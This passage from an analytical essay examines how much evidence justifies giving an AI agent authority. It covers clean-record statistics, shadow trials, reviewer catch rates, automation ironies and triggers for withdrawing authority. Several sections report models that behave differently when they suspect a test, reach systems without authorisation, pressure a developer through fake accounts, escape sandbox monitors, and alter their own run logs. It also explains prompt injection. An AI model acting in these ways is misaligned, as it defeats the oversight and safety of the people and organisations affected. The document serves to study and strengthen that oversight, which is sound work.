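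Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that doubt about whether cases are independent can make a longer clean record reduce confidence in a system. In their conservative calculation, confidence at first rises with each clean case, then falls towards zero, because even an unreliable system can produce a very long clean run in steady, easy conditions.

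Assumptions matter as much when a clean record means that an agent never managed to do something dangerous. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has tried each step ten times and always failed. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. This record justifies allowing at least 169 attempts if the agent must start again after any failed step, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

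The cases in the agent's record may also be easier than the ones it will face later. Suppose employees handle the hardest 2% of complaints, and the agent has a clean record on the rest. If it then takes over everything and gets one in ten of the hard cases wrong, its overall failure rate will be one in 500, twice the shop's limit.

Human approval has a similar effect. Taneja and Weber point out that if reviewers catch the bad cases, a run of clean results partly reflects the reviewers' work. The shop should therefore judge the agent by its uncorrected drafts. It also needs to know how carefully employees read those drafts, because an approved draft can still be wrong.

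Undetected failures make a record look cleaner than it is. If the shop notices only one wrong refund in ten, it needs about 30,000 apparently clean cases, not 3,000, to support an upper limit of one wrong refund in 1,000. Such a low detection rate is plausible, because customers who would complain about a refund that was too small may not report one that was too large.

A coding agent's record can also count tasks as successes when there is no recorded check of the work. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. Of the tasks the agent marked complete after editing files, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the claim of completion. The share without a successful check may be higher, because the study included failed checks, or lower, because it missed any checks the developer made outside the agent.

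Recording the type of each failure also helps. Salako and Muhammad examined a safety monitor for a driverless car, which can either miss a danger or react to one that is not there. After one failure, an assessor who considered its type sometimes needed about 1,000 times as many further clean cases to regain confidence as one who ignored it. Under weaker prior assumptions, no number of clean cases was enough. The shop should likewise keep separate counts of false claims paid and genuine claims refused.

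Finally, the shop can mislead itself by deciding when to stop the test after seeing the results. Suppose it plans 2,995 cases and, if exactly one fails, extends the test to 4,742. Either length is correct if planned from the start, but combining them gives an agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Restarting the count after every failure is much worse. An agent with that failure rate will eventually have 2,995 clean cases in a row, after an average of about 19,000 refunds, or a little over six months at 100 a day. Taneja and Weber's system restarts its count whenever a reviewer rejects an action. They treat the extra approvals as a burden on the operator, but the rule also means that an agent at the limit will pass if it keeps trying.

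Testing many agents at once also creates more chances for one to pass by luck. If a company tests 100 agents that are all exactly at the limit, about five will pass. Requiring more clean cases from each agent reduces this number. To prevent the other two errors, the company should set the number of cases and permitted failures before the test begins, and count every failure.

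## What must be shown besides a clean record?

A clean record supports an AI agent's authority only for actions of the same size, under the same operating conditions and with the same software version. Before giving the agent more authority, an organisation needs other evidence. It can gather this by searching for new hazards, causing faults on purpose, recording the agent's choices without carrying them out, starting with a limited release, practising undoing mistakes, and asking someone who gains nothing from approval to check the results. This evidence matters more for AI agents than it did for older machines because developers replace the underlying models within months and some models detect when they are being tested.

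### The limits of a record

Several organisations went beyond the evidence they had. Boeing raised MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without redoing its safety analysis. The Army reused Safeguard's automatic logic, which was built for a nearly empty sky, in the Patriot, which operated in crowded airspace. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software update.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. Suppose a trading agent passes tests that assume a calm market, and then prices start to swing wildly. The agent hasn't changed and the test results are still correct, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone. Shajari proposes software that would then reduce the agent's authority, and has tried it with a simulated broker.

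If applied too strictly, this principle would make every record useless, because tomorrow's refunds always differ a little from yesterday's. A shop has to judge which differences could affect the failure rate. A new layout for the complaint form probably won't, but raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 might, because fraudsters who study the agent could then gain up to ten times as much from each refund.

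### Hazard analysis and fault tests

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, including ways that have never occurred. The shop should repeat its analysis before raising the limit. When Boeing and the FAA repeated theirs for the 737 MAX, they found a computer fault that had played no part in either crash.

An analysis can still miss failures that the analysts didn't imagine, or rest on a bad assumption, as Boeing's did when it assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Unimagined failures are a bigger problem with AI agents, because nobody can list everything a language model might do with a complaint, whereas an engineer can list most of the ways a valve can fail. It is easier to list what the agent's permissions allow, such as deleting the live database at PocketOS.

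In a fault test, the shop breaks something on purpose. It might give the agent a stale order record, or cut the connection just after a payment to see whether the agent pays twice. Such tests show whether safeguards work when they are needed, something a clean record rarely shows. A few staged collisions with a dummy might have shown what Cruise's cars would do after hitting someone.

Fault tests do not show how often a fault will arise in practice, and testers tend to try faults one at a time rather than in combination. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs. A company could test every pair on a software agent overnight, which would be far harder with an aircraft.

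The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once ran a fault test by accident. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that a misconfiguration had made impossible. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage because AISI had secured those systems. A solvable task might never have exposed this behaviour.

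### Record-only trials and limited release

In a record-only trial, which engineers often call shadow mode, the agent decides each real case, but only an employee's decision takes effect. The shop then compares the two decisions to find disagreements on current cases, at almost no risk. Employees can be wrong too, so someone has to examine the disagreements before blaming the agent.

The method suits single decisions better than long tasks. Suppose a coding agent would choose the same next step as a person 95% of the time. Over a ten-step task, the chance that they agree at every step is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of tasks, the agent's plan diverges from the person's work, and from then on the trial can't show what would have happened if the agent had been in charge. The trial also doesn't show how customers will respond to the agent, or whether fraudsters will target it once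 it can make payments, since they have little reason to attack it before then.

A limited release exposes the agent to those responses while keeping the possible harm small. Some behaviour appears only in real use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, emerged during monitored internal use. The institute wants control to depend less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

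A small release is weak evidence about rare failures. If the shop lets the agent handle one refund in every hundred, the agent will handle about 30 in a month, and 30 clean cases rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. The shop would learn faster if the agent handled many small refunds instead of a few of every size, but it would learn little about large ones.

### Practising the undo

The shop can prove that it can undo an agent's actions only by trying. It can delete records in a copy of its database and time the recovery, or send a wrong refund to a test account and try to get it back. These tests would expose a broken backup, like the one that failed for the Swedish television series.

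A successful test can justify more authority on a shorter record. In the earlier example, a $500 refund limit required a failure rate below one in 10,000, which took about 30,000 clean cases to show. If the test shows that the agent notices and recovers four out of five wrong payments, the average loss from a mistake falls from $500 to $100. The tolerable failure rate then rises to one in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 clean cases to show. At 100 refunds a day, that takes two months instead of ten.

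This calculation depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. Even a perfect restore function doesn't help with a wrong payment that nobody spots. Some effects also spread beyond the shop's systems. For example, correcting a customer's address in the database won't bring back a letter already sent to the wrong house.

### Review by someone who does not gain

A manager who will receive a bonus for cutting refund costs should not be the one who approves the agent. An outside reviewer is more likely to question a convenient assumption. For example, WMSC did not run the trains, so it had less to gain than WMATA from treating the Metro's overruns as merely a reliability problem.

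Independent reviewers can still miss what the organisation does not show them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that the reviewers relied entirely on the company's report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

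METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR worked unpaid, which removes one motive for leniency, but it still needed the company's cooperation. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. This arrangement is better than no outside review, but it gave METR less power than the FAA had in its 737 MAX review, when the FAA could keep the aircraft grounded until it was satisfied.

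### How far the older cases apply

The older cases apply most directly to the controls around an agent. A limit on outgoing orders would have stopped Knight's router whether the orders came from old code or an AI model. Separate databases, payment caps and access tokens work the same way, and engineers can test them with conventional methods.

The older cases are a poorer guide to the agent's own behaviour. The FAA can use engine shutdown rates to decide how far an airliner may fly because an engine does one job, whereas an AI agent may do hundreds of jobs while an outsider may be trying to change its behaviour. But a refund agent that can only look up an order and propose a payment has more in common with a Metro train than with a coding agent that can run any command.

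*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, explains why open-ended tasks are hard to check. It is easy to check whether a train has stopped at the marker. But if someone tells an agent to "fix the vendor issue", the right response might be to open a ticket, issue a credit or refer the matter to the lawyers. Until someone defines success, nobody can count failures or calculate a failure rate.

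They also point out that two steps can each be permitted but forbidden in combination. A company might let an employee draft a payment instruction or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. A gate that tests each kind of action separately would miss this, so the shop also needs to test complete tasks.

### Approval for a new model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with the model, is dated 1 September. The company released the next version ten weeks later, on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In that time, a shop with 100 refunds a day would collect about 7,000 cases, which is enough for the $50 limit but far short of the 30,000 needed for $500. If releases kept this pace and the shop always switched to the newest model, it would change models about four times before it reached 30,000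 cases.

New versions usually improve on average but sometimes get worse in particular ways. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of conduct but was slightly more susceptible to harmful instructions from the business deploying it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every test of resistance to planted instructions, but in tests of agents it refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

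Starting over each time would be wasteful. The shop could run its 3,000 saved cases through both models and have employees check only those where the models disagree. If the models disagree on 2%, employees would check 60 cases. This catches many changes for the worse but misses cases that both models get wrong, and saved cases show little about tasks the old agent never handled. A record-only trial or a short limited release would cover some of these gaps.

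The shop could instead keep the old model, along with its record and known faults. Even then, Shajari would reconsider the agent's authority after a relevant change to its prompt, tools or stored memory. The amount of new evidence should depend on the change. The shop doesn't need 3,000 new cases after correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, but it might after connecting the agent to a second payment system.

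### Many copies and one fault

Suppose 100 shops each have a clerk with a 1% chance of misreading a new refund rule. On average, one shop gets the rule wrong. If all 100 shops instead use copies of one agent with the same 1% chance, the average is still one, but usually no shop gets the rule wrong and occasionally all of them do. A clean first week across the agent's 100 shops is therefore closer to one piece of evidence that it read the rule correctly than to 100.

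The fault can also lie in the agents' environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

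Asking a second model to check the first offers some protection, as long as the two do not make the same mistakes. During AISI's security testing, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to get malicious code into real software by using fake accounts to pressure the software's developer. AISI researchers then simulated the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the problem most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results. Buying the second model from another supplier may therefore help less than it seems.

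### Planted instructions

An enemy could try to fool a Patriot missile system's radar but could not send it orders in plain English. Outsiders can send an AI agent something close to orders by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document it reads, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a customer's complaint might include a line saying that the manager has already approved a $500 refund.

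Models are getting better at resisting this. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, made for such attacks. But a good ranking does not make an agent safe from a persistent attacker. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A message that works on one copy of the agent may also work on all the others.

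A clean record is especially weak evidence here, because the failure rate depends on who is trying to cause one. The agent may have handled 3,000 honest complaints and never met an attacker. A better test is to pay skilled people to attack it and let them adapt when an attempt fails. They may still miss a method that someone discovers next month, so a payment cap outside the agent's control remains useful however well the agent does on the test.

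### Models that notice tests

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves much the same outside the test. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model could consider this without changing its behavior, so the 96% figure does not show how many results were affected.

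Anthropic has examined the model's internal activity to try to measure how the suspicion of being tested affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice by Mythos 5.2. For three earlier Claude models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

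Two smaller experiments suggest that the effect can be large:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark, this fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.
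- In a 2025 experiment, researchers edited models' written reasoning to remove signs that they had noticed a test. The rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*.

An extreme example shows how much this could weaken a gate. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 3,000 invented refunds, and the agent recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 300 show how it will treat real customers. If it makes no mistakes on those either, the shop can rule out only failure rates above 1%, which is ten times its limit of one in 1,000.

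Many mistakes depend less on whether an agent suspects a test. An agent that misunderstands a stale order record will probably do so either way. The danger that an agent will behave differently in tests is greatest when it could do the right thing but sometimes chooses not to, for example by breaking a rule to finish a task.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models' awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe". In the same report, the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm, from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

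Later results look better but are hard to interpret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept its risk rating at low, but noted that the model suspects tests more often, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside commentator, tentatively agrees with the rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test.

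Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In the AISI simulations, Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that the people it was attacking were not real. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation, though good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight.

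AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data and tool responses can give a test away, so more realistic tests should help. A record-only trial is an easier option for the shop because the complaints are real. The shop should keep the agent's tools and instructions identical to those in normal service, so that they do not reveal that the payments are switched off.

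### Cheap tests and searchable logs

Agents are also much cheaper to test than older machines. At the prices Anthropic announced for Mythos 5.2, a simulated refund with 5,000 tokens (pieces of text) of input and 500 of output costs about six cents. The 30,000 cases for a $500 limit would cost about $1,800.

Investigators can also repeat an agent's failure with small changes, as AISI did, to see what a different instruction would have done, which isn't possible with a real aircraft crash. They can also search past behaviour on a scale that would be impossible for most older systems. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

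A log search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four incidents because the company had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. A shop that searches only the logs it expects to matter could make the same mistake.

A good log need not take much storage. Khan and Kumar built a log for coding agents that took up a fifth of the space of the original transcripts and made any later tampering detectable. It also separated the changes an agent requested from those that succeeded. About 1% of requested file changes never took effect, so a log of requests alone would have been wrong about them. Storing raw transcripts also risks exposing credentials, since 16 of the 45 sessions studied contained text that looked like passwords or access keys.

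Logs are less useful if nobody can recognise bad behaviour in them. AISI tested whether a monitor that saw only an agent's actions could detect escapes from simulated sandboxes. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

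凤凰网科技 reports that some of OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own runs, though METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with its recorded reasoning. An organisation that relies on logs as evidence should store them where the agent has no permission to change them.

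## Can human supervision make up for missing evidence?

Supervision can make up for some missing evidence if the supervisor catches mistakes. If an employee stops three out of four of a refund agent's mistakes before any money moves, the shop can tolerate an agent that makes four times as many mistakes as it could accept without supervision. But in recent experiments, people caught anywhere from 14% to 76% of the bad actions or faulty work they reviewed. In one experiment, most people who missed a fault felt confident that there was none. A shop that relies on supervision therefore needs evidence of how many mistakes the supervisor catches, as well as how many the agent makes.

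### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automating an industrial process can make the human operator's job harder. In outline, the argument is:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well. The operator keeps the rest, including emergencies that nobody planned for.
2. The operator seldom does the routine work by hand, so skill fades.
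3. Meanwhile the operator has to watch for faults that hardly ever occur. Even motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.
4. When the machine fails, the operator needs more skill than usual but has less.

It follows that better automation can require more training. The US Army did the opposite with its Patriot crews.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes three problems in how people use automation. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, as when an employee approves the refund agent's drafts unread. "Disuse" is relying on it too little, as when an employee redoes by hand what the agent does well. "Abuse" is when designers or managers introduce automation without regard for its effect on people. For example, a manager might dismiss the experienced clerks and ask the last one to check 1,000 drafts a day. That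 allows 29 seconds for each, so telling the clerk to concentrate harder would not help much. The paper adds that abuse can cause both misuse and disuse.

### When the machine hands back control

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues examined Bainbridge's trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked these degrees of automation from lowest to highest and measured how closely the ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

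The average was 0.51 across 16 experiments while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine when it broke down and people had to take over. Ignoring ties, this means the more automated version did better in about three out of four comparisons while the automation worked, and worse in about two out of three after it failed.

The loss was largest when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. For the refund agent, this is the step from summarising a customer's order history to proposing an amount. That finding comes from only six experiments, few of which measured performance after a failure. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and rankings do not show how large the losses were.

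Automation can still be worth this loss. Suppose a clerk working alone gets 2% of 100,000 claims wrong, or 2,000. With an agent, the error rate falls to 0.5%, but the agent breaks down on 100 claims, and the clerk, now out of practice, gets half of those wrong, for a total of about 550 errors. The agent therefore reduces total harm unless a mistake during a breakdown does more than about 30 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

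In aviation it can do far more harm. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night with 216 passengers and 12 crew, according to BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two co-pilots had to take over. The French investigators found that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the aircraft, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean, killing everyone aboard.

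The autopilot disconnected because it lacked reliable speed readings, so the pilots took over without them too. They had to work out what had failed while flying by hand at cruising altitude, which airline pilots rarely do. We can't tell from one crash how often crews cope with such a handover, but this one shows that relying on pilots to take over can be a poor fallback, even with trained professionals at the controls.

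### When the person should give way

Giving a person final authority can also cause an accident. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

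TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that a controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend at almost the same time. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that international rules were ambiguous about whether pilots had to follow TCAS instructions, although the German investigators said the system's design required it. The investigators also blamed the controller's employer for poor training and safety management.

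There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. They missed each other by 35 feet, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

After Überlingen, international rules required pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. Pilots still flew the manoeuvre, but a controller could no longer overrule the system. The added authority made sense because TCAS does one narrow job, works within seconds and coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller could not see the instructions it had given the crews. An AI agent with the authority to overrule a clerk about a suspicious refund would rarely have such an advantage.

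### How people approve agents' actions

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by the summer of 2026. These rates alone don't show that users approve requests out of habit, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also reports that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This is better evidence of habit, but it is imperfect, since someone may reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach.

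*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. This is a problem for the gate described earlier, which lets an agent act alone once people approve about 95% of its proposals. On average, people already approve Claude Code's requests often enough to pass that gate, whether or not they read them.

Many users also approve whole classes of action in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically any command.

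As users gain experience, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that people were steering the agent, but they provide little evidence about whether users would stop a dangerous command in time, which at PocketOS would have meant within nine seconds.

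Human involvement was also lower in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for developers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although an agent has no reason to ask when it is confident but wrong.

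*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had not made the effect clear. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

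Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session's approval requests. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The company published these results to justify making the automatic check the default, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been protecting their own projects. Still, the decline within a session is what vigilance research would predict, and a rate of 17% was poor to begin with.

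The testers would also have added little to the automatic check. It missed 116 commands, and they caught only six of those, or 5%. But the check did worse on another test, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers had more time and still missed most faults. Thirty-six people who knew Python worked with a coding agent whose code sometimes passed the supplied checks despite being faulty. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should be zero.

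Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond what the study required. But only 35 of the 71 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, because many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed the fault.

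Skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Anthropic similarly found that, among real Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts in the task ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices.

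A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came right after an obvious one. When a correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually erodes the skills it requires. Their evidence comes largely from older automation and other uses of AI, and there are still few long-term measurements of people who supervise agents. But one person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said "my coding skills are getting rusty".

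### Better information and fewer requests

People make better decisions when they can see what an action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

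They gave 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| User's restriction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, linked to the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

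More information clearly helped, but the benefit of the last step was statistically uncertain. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in normal use, which probably kept people alert. The experiment also assumed that the software behind the display had found the relevant facts. In a separate test, that software missed about 11% of violations.

A clearer display can also mislead. In three studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in agents' step-by-step logs. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

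Reducing the number of requests is not enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action let through 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group reviewed only ten actions, because a model had filtered out those it considered safe, but let through 46% of the overreaching ones.

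A third group wrote rules in advance. They could have banned whole categories of action, such as deletion, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, they blocked fewer of these actions than people who reviewed every action one by one.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Among those asked to review every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. That is still high, given that the remaining actions include reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

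### When approval is a real safeguard

The value of a reviewer depends on the share of mistakes they catch. A shop that accepts one wrong refund in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean drafts if nobody reviews the agent's work. If a reviewer catches half the mistakes, the agent itself can make twice as many, and 1,500 clean drafts are enough. The catch rates from the experiments would give:

| Reviewers | Mistakes caught | Clean drafts needed |
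|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 2,850 |
| All of Anthropic's testers | 14% | 2,600 |
| Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 1,800 |
| Volunteers with the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues | 76% | 700 |

None of these people were checking refunds, so the shop should measure its own reviewers. It can slip wrong drafts among the real ones, with the payments disabled, and count how many the employee stops. If the employee catches all of 30 planted mistakes, the shop can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of mistakes like those. The shop should test both early and late in a shift, and plant mistakes rarely enough that the employee does not expect them.

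A high catch rate is more likely if the employee:

- sees few requests, mainly for payments that are large or hard to recover;
- has enough time for each, and no target that rewards fast approval;
- can check the claim against payment records or photographs, and does not depend on the agent's summary;
- still settles some claims without the agent, to keep in practice.

Meeting these conditions takes time. At 33 seconds each, 100 drafts a day take 55 minutes, which a small shop can manage. A shop with 1,000 drafts a day would need more than nine hours, so it would have to leave most small refunds to the agent and its payment cap to give the employee time to read the large ones.

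## What should trigger a reduction, and how should it be carried out?

An organisation should reduce an AI agent's authority after a single severe event, when errors or near misses become more common, when the model or its operating conditions change, or when nobody can reliably see what the agent is doing. The organisation will often have to act before it understands the cause. How much authority to remove depends on what will do the work instead, because a slow or careless replacement can do more harm than the agent.

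### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Supporting case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single severe event | Replit barred its agent from changing live data after one deletion | The harm has already happened |
| A rising rate of errors or near misses | Metro's overruns led its safety commission to refuse the Green Line | It needs many cases and an accurate count |
| A change in the model or operating conditions | Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software update | Most changes are harmless |
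| Loss of monitoring or honest reporting | California suspended Cruise partly for misrepresenting a crash | The machine itself may be working well |

A single event can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is. In October 2021, driverless car company Pony.AI's test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. California's DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA later found that rare rounding errors had shut down the driving software less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. The fault affected three cars, and Pony.AI corrected it straight away. The DMV reinstated the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

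The DMV couldn't have known in October how rare the fault was, though the withdrawal looks excessive in hindsight. Its only penalties until April 2026 were suspending or revoking a permit, so in 2023 it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now also restrict a company's hours or require a test driver under certain conditions. Smaller restrictions like these let a regulator act on weaker evidence.

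A near miss or a forecast can justify a reduction before anyone is hurt. In 2018, the FAA projected up to 15 fatal 737 MAX crashes, but nobody had specified what action such a projection should trigger. A limit on projected crashes, written down in advance, would have forced a decision that winter.

Hospitals offer an example of changed operating conditions. The Epic Sepsis Model is software that alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, less than four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that daily alerts across the 24 hospitals had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%.

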